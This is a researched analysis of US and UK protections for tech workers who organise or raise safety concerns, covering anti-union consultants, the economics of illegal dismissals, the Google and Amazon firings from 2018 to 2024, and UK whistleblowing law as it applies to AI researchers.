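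Poydock and colleagues (2026) adjust the $338 million for inflation, to $442 million, and add law firms' fees to reach about $1.7 billion. They estimate the fees by scaling up from six large firms, assuming that half of what those firms' labour lawyers earn comes from labour law. The fees probably include some routine work for companies that already have unions. Both papers come from the Economic Policy Institute, which Fortune (2026) calls progressive and pro-union. The industry is clearly large, but $1.7 billion is a rough guess at its size.

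### The employers' case

Employers and their lawyers say that consultants help staff make an informed choice. A union organiser is also an advocate, and may not mention dues or the risk of a strike when asking a colleague to sign a card. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues that time before the vote lets an employer explain the drawbacks that organisers leave out. Unions won 77% of the 57 fastest elections under a new rule, which Fisher Phillips' *NLRB “Quickie Election” Rule Providing a Big Boost to Unions* (2016) attributes to employees having had less time to weigh the facts.

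A study by Dong and Le (2022) gives this argument some support. American unions must publish financial reports, and those above a threshold must disclose more detail. Dong and Le compared unions just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. The unions that had to disclose more filed fewer petitions, received fewer votes and won less often. The effects were strongest when the employer had hired consultants.

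So consultants probably pass on accurate information that changes votes, though they may select it carefully. Dong and Le's design isolates the effect of disclosure rather than of hiring a consultant, since employers still chose when to hire one.

In 2016 the consulting firm Sparta Solutions agreed to work for Biery Cheese at $375 an hour for each of four consultants, according to McNicholas and colleagues. Half the fee depended on the union losing, and Sparta would receive another $25,000 if the workers withdrew their petition. A consultant on those terms may still tell employees the truth, but has little reason to tell them anything in the union's favour. Employers who want an informed vote could let staff skip the consultant's meetings and tell them beforehand who the consultant is and what the fee depends on.

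### Do consultants and delay change results?

In Bronfenbrenner's survey, unions won 43% of elections when the employer had hired a consultant and 52% when it had not. The consultants' own effect could be larger than this gap if employers hire them mainly where they expect a close contest, or smaller if the employers that hire them are also more hostile in other ways.

Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same survey, unions won 91% of the elections in which the employer filed objections and 46% of the rest. The gap arises because employers file objections after losing, not because objections help unions win.

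Win rates also leave out campaigns that never reach a vote, including those where a consultant persuades workers to give up before the election. Unions won 81% of elections in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions’ Organizing Hot Streak Shows Signs of Cooldown* (2025), partly because organisers have become good at choosing contests they can win.

The evidence on how delay affects union elections is conflicting. A Bloomberg Government analysis reported by The Daily Signal found that unions won 87% of elections held 11 to 15 days after they were requested and 58% of those held after 36 to 40 days. But the quick elections may simply be the ones in which the employer put up little resistance.

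A rule change in April 2015 offers a better test. The NLRB removed several steps from the election process, and the median wait fell from 38 days to 24. The Washington Examiner's *Unions get speedier elections, but not more wins under new rule* reports that the unions' win rate went from 66% to 65% and the number of petitions stayed almost the same. The comparison is imperfect, because unions may have attempted harder contests once they expected faster votes. Still, it suggests that a two-week delay matters less than either side had thought.

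Employers may also begin opposing a union before it asks for an election. Bronfenbrenner found that 23% of the charges against employers in her sample came before that request.

### How often employers dismiss organisers

McNicholas and colleagues matched all 3,620 union elections requested or held in 2016 and 2017 to charges against employers with the same name in the same city. Employers faced at least one charge in 41.5% of the elections. They were charged with illegally dismissing someone in 19.9% to 29.6%, depending on how broadly dismissal is defined. In groups of more than 60 employees, 54.4% of elections had at least one charge. A later study by the institute found charges in 39% of elections between 2019 and 2022, according to Labor Tribune.

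A charge is only an allegation that anyone can file. The NLRB issued a formal complaint on 37% of the charges in Bronfenbrenner's sample, and 45% of the charges ended in a settlement or a ruling for the union. Matching by name and city may also have included some charges unrelated to the election. But many workers never file a charge, because they fear reprisals or expect little from winning.

In *Dropping the Ax*, Schmitt and Zipperer (2009) estimated the number of illegal dismissals rather than counting charges. They started with the 1,224 cases in 2000 in which the employer had offered a worker the job back. Older research suggested that 51% of such cases arose from union campaigns and that each involved 2.2 workers on average, which gave an estimate of 1,373 illegal dismissals. That year 100,815 people voted for a union, so about 1.4% of union supporters had lost their jobs illegally.

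Schmitt and Zipperer estimated that employers illegally dismissed someone in 26% of union campaigns between 2001 and 2007. They also estimated that about one in five activists could expect to be dismissed, but for that figure they assumed that activists were a tenth of union supporters and that employers dismissed only activists.

In *The Perils of Union Activism Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Christlieb and King (2007), two lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, criticized an earlier edition of the study. They pointed out that 912 of the 1,042 reinstatement cases in 2005 had ended in informal settlements, and companies sometimes settle weak claims to save legal fees. The lawyers counted only cases with a ruling against the employer, and used a much lower estimate of how many arose from union campaigns. On that basis, they estimated that employers illegally fired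 one activist in 77.

The lawyers' figure is probably too low. The NLRB encourages settlements, so a count of rulings leaves out employers that broke the law and settled. The lawyers also took their estimate of campaign cases from the Center for Union Facts, a group critical of unions, without checking it themselves. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates.

The effect of dismissals is even harder to determine. Unions in Bronfenbrenner's survey won 49% of elections in which the employer had dismissed activists and 50% of the others. Employers may dismiss people mostly where the union is strong, which would hide the harm to the union's chances of winning. A 2008 study by John-Paul Ferguson followed 22,382 petitions and found that an unfair labor practice charge of any kind was associated with a 25% lower chance of holding an election. Dismissals that scare workers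 off before the vote could explain this, but the study does not prove that the employer's conduct was the cause.

### Does breaking the law pay?

An employer that cared only about money would compare the cost of an illegal dismissal with what it might gain. The economist Anna Stansbury works through this comparison in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA?* (2021). Illegally dismissing an organiser pays if

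*fall in the chance of a union × loss the union would cause > expected cost of the dismissal*

Stansbury imagines a company with 500 workers and estimates that a union would cost its shareholders $60,000 per worker, or $30 million in all. She assumes that the company fires an organiser who earns an average wage, that the NLRB is certain to catch it, and that the organiser is out of work for six months. The company would owe $39,790 in back pay ($38.26 an hour for 26 weeks of 40 hours) and spend $4,425 on hiring a replacement, for a total of $44,215.

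Dividing $44,215 by $30 million gives about 0.15%, so the dismissal pays if it lowers the chance of a union by as little as 0.15 percentage points, for example from 50% to 49.85%. If the company has only a 50% chance of being caught, the threshold falls to about 0.08 points.

The $30 million figure is the weakest number. It comes from *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms* (Lee and Mas, 2009), which studied share prices around union elections from 1961 to 1999. On average, a union win cost shareholders at least $40,500 per worker, or about $60,000 in 2020 dollars. But when Lee and Mas compared narrow wins with narrow losses, the effect was close to zero. If unions don't reduce shareholder value, shareholders gain nothing from an illegal dismissal. Stansbury uses the larger figure because close elections may not be typical. She also shows that a company with only $2 million at stake would need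 a fall of 2.2 points, which is still small.

Stansbury leaves out damage to the company's reputation and legal fees. If the case cost $500,000 to defend, the threshold in her main example would rise to about 1.8 points. The calculation also predates the NLRB's 2022 decision in *Thryv* to order compensation for other financial losses. None of these changes makes the required effect very large. But Stansbury shows only how small an effect a dismissal would need to have, and the studies above do not settle whether dismissals have that effect.

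### The same calculation for an AI researcher

Suppose the organiser is instead a researcher on $400,000 a year who finds an equally well-paid job after one month. Back pay then covers only that month, or $33,333 before interest. That is less than Stansbury's average worker would receive, although the researcher earns five times as much. Suppose also that recruiting a replacement costs the company $100,000.

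The loss from a union is harder to guess. Stansbury's $60,000 is about nine months' pay for her average worker. Nine months' pay for 500 researchers earning $400,000 a year would be $150 million, so the table shows both amounts. The last row adds $1 million in lost equity that the researcher's new employer does not replace. All the figures for the researcher are illustrative assumptions.

| | Owed to the employee | Cost of replacement | Loss from a union | Dismissal pays if it lowers the chance of a union by |
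|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average worker, six months without a job** | $39,790 | $4,425 | $30 million | 0.15 points |
| **Researcher, one month without a job** | $33,333 | $100,000 | $30 million | 0.44 points |
| **Same researcher, larger loss** | $33,333 | $100,000 | $150 million | 0.09 points |
| **Same researcher, with lost equity** | $1,033,333 | $100,000 | $150 million | 0.76 points |

Most of the cost in the two middle rows is for recruitment, which the company would also have to pay for if the researcher resigned. The penalty for breaking the law is $33,333, or one month's salary. Lost equity could make the penalty far larger, but only if the NLRB ordered compensation for it and the order survived an appeal.

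Most AI researchers who have organised so far have written letters rather than sought a union, so their employers have something different at stake than in a union campaign. The eight researchers, for example, want six weeks to test a model instead of one. If their employer expects the delay to cost $20 million, it gains financially from dismissing one of them as long as that lowers the chance of a delay by 0.67 percentage points. If their letter deals only with danger to the public, Section 7 probably does not protect it, and the company may owe no back pay.

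A dismissal might also make the delay more likely. The story could reach the press, and colleagues with offers elsewhere could leave. Replacing three of them would cost another $300,000 on the same assumptions, more than twice the cost of the original dismissal, and the company would lose people who know how its models work. For a company that depends on scarce specialists, the risk of such losses is probably a stronger deterrent than anything the NLRB can order.

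Fear may nevertheless harm an open letter more than a union campaign, because union elections use a secret ballot. A warehouse worker who has seen an organiser dismissed can still vote for the union without the employer finding out, whereas a researcher who signs an open letter by name can be identified.

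## Dismissals of protesting staff at Google and Amazon, 2018 to 2024

Google's management gave way to a staff petition against a government contract in 2018. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a different government contract. In the years between, Google and Amazon each dismissed organisers for breaking company rules, and each settled with them before a judge ruled on the dismissals.

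### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, but most of its staff learned about it only in early 2018. Employees wrote a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that Google and its contractors would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April and about 4,000 a month later. About a dozen employees resigned.

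On 1 June, two months after the letter became public, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, so Google lost little directly by giving it up, although managers had hoped it would lead to larger ones. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

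In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law. The weapons pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could rewrite it without asking anyone because it was company policy, not a contract. The classified military deal came fourteen months after the deletion.

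Google's staff won their largest concession on military AI with little help from labour law. Google is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing the Maven letter, so no case tested whether Section 7 protected the signatories. It probably did not, because the letter was about war and not about their own jobs.

### IRI Consultants and Project Vivian

In 2019 a group of Google employees campaigned against cloud contracts with US Customs and Border Protection. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that three of the organisers, Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers, had found internal documents suggesting that Google intended to seek such work. Duke, Waldman and another engineer, Kathryn Spiers, had taken part in early efforts to form a union.

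By then, Google's legal department was preparing for a union campaign in an effort code-named Project Vivian. According to Presnell on Privileges' *Spinning Straw into Privilege Gold?* (2022), a lawyer's analysis of the later rulings, the project began after employees of a staffing agency, some of whom worked at a Google site, successfully petitioned for a union. The in-house lawyer in charge hired IRI Consultants and later declared that she needed the firm's help to advise Google on a possible union election.

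Paul Bogas, the NLRB judge who examined some of the project's documents, thought they went well beyond legal advice. They included anti-union messages for employees, training for managers on campaigning among their staff, and updates on how employees were receiving the campaign. Google's director of employment law described the aim as "to engage employees more positively and convince them that unions suck". A Google lawyer suggested finding "a respected voice" to publish an article advising tech workers not to unionise, and IRI drafted one.

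Google told Vice that IRI was one of dozens of outside advisers and had worked for it only "for a short period". Google also said the judge had mischaracterised the documents. Paying for arguments against unionising is lawful, but the documents could have helped the NLRB's lawyers show that Google was hostile to organising.

### The 2019 dismissals

In November 2019 Google dismissed Duke, Waldman, Rivers and a fourth engineer, Laurence Berland, for what it called "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies". Berland replied that any employee could open the documents and calendars in question (Abril, 2020). A few weeks later Google dismissed Spiers, who had written code for a pop-up message that colleagues saw when they visited IRI's website or Google's community guidelines. The message read, "Googlers have the right to participate in protected concerted activities." Google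 said that she too had broken its data security policies (Fortune, 2020).

The NLRB case *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer* began with a charge filed on 3 December 2019. A year later the agency issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on several workers and dismissed two of them, Berland and Spiers. It had rejected the claims of Duke, Waldman and Rivers, but took them up on appeal after President Biden replaced the General Counsel, so their outcome depended partly on who held that post. At the hearing, which opened in August 2021, Google's lawyer said that employees have no right to protest against the company's clients.

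Berland had already settled privately in July 2021, with the NLRB's approval, according to records obtained by Fortune (2021). For the others, the case became a dispute over the Project Vivian documents. Google withheld about 1,500 of them as confidential communications with its lawyers. Bogas read 80 and accepted that argument for nine. He found that IRI, at Google's request, had sent material through outside lawyers to make it look privileged. In January 2022 he ordered Google to release about 180 more documents and called its position "to put it charitably, an overreach", according to Computer Weekly.

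Google sought permission to appeal. It pointed out, correctly according to Presnell on Privileges, that Bogas had read only two of seven binders. It also argued that a company lawyer may use a consultant's work to prepare legal advice without giving up confidentiality. That argument is reasonable for some kinds of consulting, but it is harder to see how it covers a draft newspaper article. The parties settled in March 2022, so nobody ruled on the appeal. The NLRB did not object, and the judge dismissed the case two days later, as Dave and Love report for Reuters.

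The settlement came almost 28 months after the first dismissals. Its terms are secret, the documents will stay private, and none of the four engineers got their job back. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said that Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had been due to face cross-examination. Spiers told Vice that "there is no real recourse." She called the result about as much of a victory as the NLRB could deliver, but she had spent two years on the case because she wanted to return to work.

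None of this settles whether the data rules were Google's real reason for the dismissals. To defend that explanation, Google would have needed to show that it also dismissed people who had opened similar files but had not organised. Duke said that staff had protested when Google introduced the access policy because they expected the company to enforce it selectively against people it disliked. Google's explanation looks weakest in Spiers's case. It could object to an engineer using an internal tool to send her own message, but the message told colleagues about a legal right and appeared when they looked up a firm Google had hired to advise on labour unrest.

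### Amazon's dismissal of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa designed user interfaces at Amazon and helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that pressed the company to cut its emissions. When the pandemic began, they used the group to publicise warehouse workers' demands. In April 2020 they invited colleagues to an online event for warehouse and office staff, and Amazon dismissed them both shortly afterwards. *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* (Day, 2021) quotes Costa as saying, "That's the bomb that set them off." Some employees called in sick in protest, and a vice president, Tim Bray, resigned.

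According to GeekWire, Amazon said it had dismissed the women for repeatedly breaking its external communications policy, regardless of the content of their statements. It had warned Costa about the policy before the pandemic, after she criticised its climate record in the press, which supports Amazon's claim that it was enforcing an existing rule. But Section 7 allows employees to speak publicly about working conditions, so a rule that makes them ask permission first may itself be unlawful. The NLRB docket for *Amazon.com Services LLC* lists both coercive rules and the dismissals as allegations.

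UFCW 21, a union of grocery and health workers in Washington State, filed the charge on 1 October 2020, shortly before the six-month filing deadline. It did not represent anyone at Amazon, but the law lets a union file for workers who ask it to. NLRB staff concluded in April 2021 that the evidence supported the two women, and the agency issued a complaint in May. The parties settled on 29 September, in the week a hearing was due to start and more than 17 months after the dismissals.

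Cunningham and Costa said that Amazon had to pay their lost wages and post a notice telling its tech and warehouse workers nationwide that it cannot dismiss people for organising. Amazon also had to prove to the union that it had posted the notice, according to UFCW 21's *Fired Amazon Workers Reach Settlement with Amazon* (2021). The announced terms did not give the two their jobs back. Amazon admitted nothing in public, so the settlement does not prove that its stated reason for dismissing them was false. But the agency's lawyers did not accept that reason, and Amazon settled before it had to defend the reason at a hearing.

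The two designers had an advantage over most critics of AI because they had campaigned about the risk of infection in warehouses, a working condition that affected their co-workers. If they had campaigned only on climate change, the case would have been much harder to win.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Protesters say the technology is being used to kill people in Gaza, which Google denies.

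Ariel Koren, a marketing manager, led early opposition to the contract inside Google. She said the company told her soon afterwards that her job was moving to São Paulo and gave her 17 days to agree to relocate or lose it. *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits, claiming retaliation* (Botros, 2022) reports that Koren did not have to move, because the other office allowed remote work. The NLRB investigated her claim of retaliation and dismissed it. Google said its own investigation had also found no retaliation. Koren resigned in August 2022. She could reasonably have found the timing suspicious, but timing alone rarely proves motive, and she had kept her job.

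Staff continued to use quieter methods. Courthouse News reported that more than 600 signed an internal letter asking Google to stop sponsoring an Israeli technology conference, and that petitions against Nimbus also circulated. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protests, said in a statement that no executive had responded to its concerns in three years.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins of about ten hours at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. More than a dozen people in Sunnyvale went up to a floor of executive offices. Some entered the unlocked, empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and taped up a banner telling him to drop Nimbus. Other signs read "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military", according to a judge's account in Legal Newsline. Police arrested nine employees.

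Google dismissed 28 people the next day. An internal memo quoted by Heath warned anyone who expected the company to overlook such conduct to "think again". The total later rose to about 50. There is little dispute that some of them stayed in Kurian's office until police removed them. But the campaign says Google also dismissed employees who had not directly taken part. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was personally involved in disruption inside its buildings. If the campaign is right about even a few employees, disruption does not explain their dismissals.

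### The protesters' legal claims

The dismissed workers filed a charge with the NLRB within two weeks. They described the protest as peaceful, non-disruptive and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work" (quoted in Duffy, *Former Google workers fired for protesting Israel deal file complaint*). They asked for their jobs back and for lost pay.

The NLRB case page *Google, LLC* lists a charge that matches the workers' charge in its date, 29 April 2024, and its allegation of retaliation. The page gives the status as open, but the NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings*, in a version from about May 2026, lists the charge as closed without giving a reason. The workers may have withdrawn it or settled, or the agency may have dismissed it. The charge does not appear to have led to a ruling on the firings.

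A similar case at Microsoft suggests how the agency's lawyers would now treat such a charge. In 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who had held a vigil and fundraiser on its campus to protest against its contracts with Israel. Security staff had repeatedly told them to move to public property nearby. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), dated 10 July, concludes that the dismissals were lawful because the event was not for "mutual aid or protection". The organisers' invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition, and one of the petition's demands was about the safety of pro-Palestinian employees. The lawyers thought this connection too indirect. They also rejected an argument that the contracts might reduce employees' pay by damaging Microsoft's reputation and profits.

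The advice is not binding, as OnLabor (2026) notes, but it shows how the General Counsel is likely to handle other protests over customers. The Google protesters had a somewhat stronger argument that their purpose was protected, because some of them carried signs about retaliation at work, but their method was harder to defend. In *Fansteel* (1939) the Supreme Court allowed an employer to dismiss workers who had seized its factory. The Board is more lenient towards short, peaceful stoppages on the premises, but in *Quietflex* (2005) it withdrew protection from workers who had stayed in their employer's car park for about 12 hours.

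The protesters have done better so far under a different law. In 2025 some of them sued in federal court under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects employees who oppose discrimination at work. They say they were protesting partly against Google's treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC* reports Google's argument that "raucous" protests defeated the claim. Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the Title VII claim go ahead in September 2025 and dismissed state-law claims. She thought it too early to decide whether the workers had lost their protection by protesting inside the offices. Few AI safety researchers could bring a claim like this one or the harassment claim in the SpaceX case.

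### Petitions, occupations and working conditions

| | Link to working conditions | Company's stated reason | Result | Time since first dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, 2018 (Maven)** | Weak | No known dismissals | Google let the contract lapse | None |
| **Google, 2019** | Strong for union organising, weak for border contracts | Data security | Secret settlements, nobody reinstated | Almost 28 months |
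| **Amazon, 2020** | Strong for warehouse safety, weak for climate | External communications policy | Lost wages and a nationwide notice | More than 17 months |
| **Google, 2024 (Nimbus)** | Disputed | Disruption | NLRB charge listed as closed, discrimination lawsuit undecided when last reported | More than 31 months |

Years of letters and petitions had not changed Google's position on Nimbus, a contract worth far more than Maven, before staff held a sit-in in Kurian's office, so the two cases do not show that petitions work and occupations fail. The sit-ins' clearest effect was to weaken the protesters' legal position by giving Google a reason for dismissal that it could defend without mentioning the contract. Microsoft took no action against one of its two organisers for launching a petition, and dismissed both only after the event on its campus. The NLRB's lawyers treated that restraint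 as evidence that the company's reason for the dismissals was genuine.

The Microsoft advice also affects how the eight researchers in the earlier example should write their letter about testing time. A paragraph about workload would help them, but perhaps not if it looks like an afterthought. The NLRB's lawyers relied on a 2012 D.C. Circuit decision about newspaper staff who wanted more control over what their paper published. The court held that employees cannot protect such a campaign by "tossing a wage claim in". The researchers would therefore need to make workload a real demand and state it in the letter itself, not in a linked document. Under current Board law, set by a 2024 decision about Home Depot, action with mainly political aims is still protected if one of its aims is to improve working conditions. The General Counsel wants the Board to overturn that decision, and a federal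 appeals court has already refused to enforce it.

Google's 2019 case and Amazon's both ended in settlements, so neither produced a precedent that later protesters could use. Settling made sense for the people involved. Burgess said it was time for her clients to move on with their lives, and Google avoided further disclosure and the questioning of a senior executive. But companies have most reason to settle when the evidence against them is worst, so the workers' strongest cases are the least likely to produce a ruling. The 2019 settlement left open a central issue in the case, whether Google's staff may protest against the company's clients.

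### The Alphabet Workers Union

In January 2021 employees of Google's parent company announced the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and open to both employees and contractors. The union did not go through an NLRB election for Google's own workforce, and Google has not recognised it, so the company has no duty to bargain with it over those employees' pay, let alone over military contracts.

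The union can still file charges, and one charge secured protection for the speech of workers who had never joined. In August 2024 Kent Walker emailed all staff telling them to "refrain from commenting" on the government's antitrust case against Google, inside or outside the company. The union filed a charge that month. The resulting agreement protects the right of all Google workers to talk about the case, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order* (2025). The NLRB docket *Google*, which appears to cover the same charge, shows a settlement in March 2025, seven months after the charge was filed. That was much quicker than any of the dismissal cases, presumably because Google could easily change an instruction. The same approach might work against an order not to discuss a model's safety, if the order was broad enough to cover working conditions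 too.

Contractors have come closer to ordinary bargaining. Writers and designers on the Google Help team, who work for the contractor Accenture Flex, voted for the union in 2023. In December 2024 they became the union's first group to win a contract, and they have since been negotiating a second with Accenture, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. Google refused to bargain, saying it was not their employer. The Board ordered it to do so in the NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* on 8 April 2026, almost two and a half years after the vote. The majority declined to order compensation for the delay, and Google can now contest the election and its status as a joint employer in court, according to Bloomberg's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026).

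The union's record on dismissals is weaker. CWA brought the 2019 case to the NLRB, but in March 2021 it stopped paying for the engineers' own lawyer, saying the agency's attorneys could handle the case. The engineers complained that it had also failed to support them as they pursued the subpoenas that uncovered Project Vivian. CWA replied that the engineers had chosen individual settlements, and that it was still litigating to establish that the law protects employees' political and social advocacy.

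## UK protection against dismissal for whistleblowers and union members

In the autumn of 2025, an engineer left Google DeepMind in disputed circumstances after giving colleagues leaflets about Google's work for the Israeli military. The British tribunal that has his claim will have to consider what information he disclosed, what he believed it showed and who received it, whereas an American labour lawyer would ask whether the leaflets were about working conditions.

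The two main statutes are the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects whistleblowers and employees who raise dangers at work, and the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which protects union members. Both apply in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own legislation. Employees have these protections from their first day, without the qualifying period required for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

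### What counts as whistleblowing

Parliament added the whistleblowing rules to the 1996 Act through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces them to scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s, in which staff had often known of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak out. The rules cover agency staff and many contractors as well as employees, so they protect some people whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

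Section 43B sets the basic tests. A worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of these:

- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- sexual harassment (since April 2026)
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

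To be protected, a whistleblower must disclose information, not just make an accusation. The Employment Appeal Tribunal illustrated the difference in *Cavendish Munro* (2010) with a hospital employee. Saying that the wards have gone uncleaned for two weeks gives information, but saying only that the hospital is ignoring health and safety rules does not. The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine* (2018), but a disclosure still needs enough specific facts to point towards a listed failure. An employee who reports that "the model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in three of ten tests" would probably meet that standard, while one who says only that "the model is unsafe" probably would not.

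A worker who reports wrongdoing can be mistaken and still be protected, provided the belief was reasonable. In *Babula* (2007), a college lecturer had reported a predecessor for what he took to be criminal incitement to hatred. The Court of Appeal held that his claim could go ahead even if no such crime had taken place. A disclosure made in bad faith can also be protected, although a tribunal can reduce compensation by up to a quarter.

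Danger to health or safety is the most useful item on the list for AI researchers. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law or relate to the researcher's own job, and it can be in another country. Unlike the catastrophic risks in SB 53, it also does not require a minimum number of victims.

The Act covers a danger that exists already or is likely to arise, and the word "likely" causes difficulty. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" in the same list to mean more probable than not. Few researchers could reasonably say that a model will more probably than not help someone to commit mass murder. But the Act refers to people being endangered, not harmed. A drunk driver endangers other people even though most drunk drivers get home without a crash, and a researcher could argue that releasing a poorly tested model does the same. A company would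 reply that the danger depends on a long chain of guesses. Specific test results would make the researcher's argument much stronger, but tribunals have yet to settle how the Act's wording applies to advanced AI.

A disclosure does not qualify for whistleblower protection if the person commits a crime by making it. An engineer on a classified contract who breaks official secrets law to expose a military use of AI therefore loses that protection.

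### Who may receive the information

Protection also depends on the recipient. Sections 43C to 43H set stricter conditions for disclosures outside the company.

| Recipient | What the worker must show in addition |
|---|---|
| **The employer** | Nothing more |
| **Someone else responsible for the failure** | A reasonable belief that the failure is mainly theirs |
| **A legal adviser** | That the disclosure was part of getting legal advice |
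| **A government minister** | That ministers appoint the employer, as with some public bodies |
| **A regulator on an official list** | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within the regulator's remit |
| **Anyone else, such as a journalist** | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no aim of personal gain, a recognised reason for going outside, and reasonable conduct overall |
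| **Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious** | The same, but without the need for a recognised reason |

A worker can have three recognised reasons for taking a concern beyond the employer and regulators. The worker has already told one of them substantially the same thing, reasonably expects punishment for telling either, or has no listed regulator to tell and reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

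The official list does not appear to include a body specifically for advanced AI. It does include Members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, which also covers dangers that work creates for the public. An AI researcher could therefore write to an MP under the easier test for disclosures to regulators, without first justifying going outside the company.

British law gives more protection than the California statutes to people who talk to outside experts. A researcher who had warned managers about a model without result could take the same warning to an organisation such as METR and have an arguable claim to protection. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, who received the information, what the employer had done about the first warning and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer.

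### Gagging terms, detriment and dismissal

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and an employer, including an employment contract or a settlement, so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement survives, so a promise never to criticise the company can still bind someone whose criticism falls outside the whistleblowing rules. So it is significant that Google told its UK staff in November 2026 that it would not enforce such a promise against leavers who criticise it, as *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports.

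Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* forbids subjecting whistleblowers to detriment, meaning punishment short of dismissal, such as a demotion, a bad review or removal from a project. It applies to acts by colleagues as well as by the employer. The employer is responsible for colleagues' acts at work unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent them.

Section 103A makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for it. Detriment is easier to prove, because under *Fecitt* (2011) the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. Partly for that reason, dismissed employees sometimes also bring detriment claims against the individuals who had them removed. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018) the Court of Appeal held two directors of an oil company personally liable for their part in dismissing its chief executive.

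British courts will look past an invented reason for a dismissal to find the real one. Kay Jhuti told her manager at Royal Mail that she suspected a colleague of breaking the rules on customer incentives. He created a false record of poor performance, and a second manager, who believed it, dismissed her. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the real reason for her dismissal was her whistleblowing, even though the second manager did not know that. A safety researcher whose manager writes false reviews in response to whistleblowing could rely on this ruling.

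*Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022) favours employers. A senior auditor raised a concern about a legal document and, in doing so, questioned the competence of the bank's head of legal, who was upset and complained. The bank dismissed the auditor. The Court of Appeal accepted that the reason was how she had treated her colleague, which could be separated from the disclosure itself. An AI company might similarly argue that it dismissed a researcher for sending a protected warning to five hundred people, or for accusing a named executive of lying, rather than for the warning itself.

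### Dangers at work

Section 100 of the 1996 Act protects employees who raise or respond to health and safety problems. If there is no safety representative or committee, or an employee cannot reasonably go through one, the employee may use "reasonable means" to tell the employer about circumstances connected with their work that seem harmful. Employees may also take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent.

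"Other persons" includes the public. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef walked out after refusing to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the section could cover danger to customers. A British tribunal would therefore not have rejected the *Orchard Park* nurses' claim merely because they spoke only for their residents. An AI researcher who refused to switch on a model could cite *Masiak*, but might struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

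The section offers less protection to people who stop work together. In *Balfour Kilpatrick v Acheson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that industrial action was not a reasonable means of telling the employer about wet conditions on a construction site. In the United States, the men who walked out of a cold machine shop in *Washington Aluminum* won on similar facts because Section 7 protects the walkout itself.

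### Union membership and activities

Section 152 of the 1992 Act makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for belonging to an independent union, using its services or taking part in its activities. Section 146 forbids lesser punishments that have the same purpose. The activities must take place outside working hours, or during them with the employer's consent. These rights apply even if the employer does not recognise the union, so staff can rely on them while seeking recognition.

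However, the activity must belong to the union. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a boatyard worker who was a union member organised a petition about unsafe machinery, and a local union official approved the text. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the petition was not a union activity, because he had acted as an employee who happened to be a member. Section 7 would very probably have protected the same petition. Today a British worker in his position could try a claim under section 100 or the whistleblowing rules, but it would depend on the danger rather than on his having acted with colleagues.

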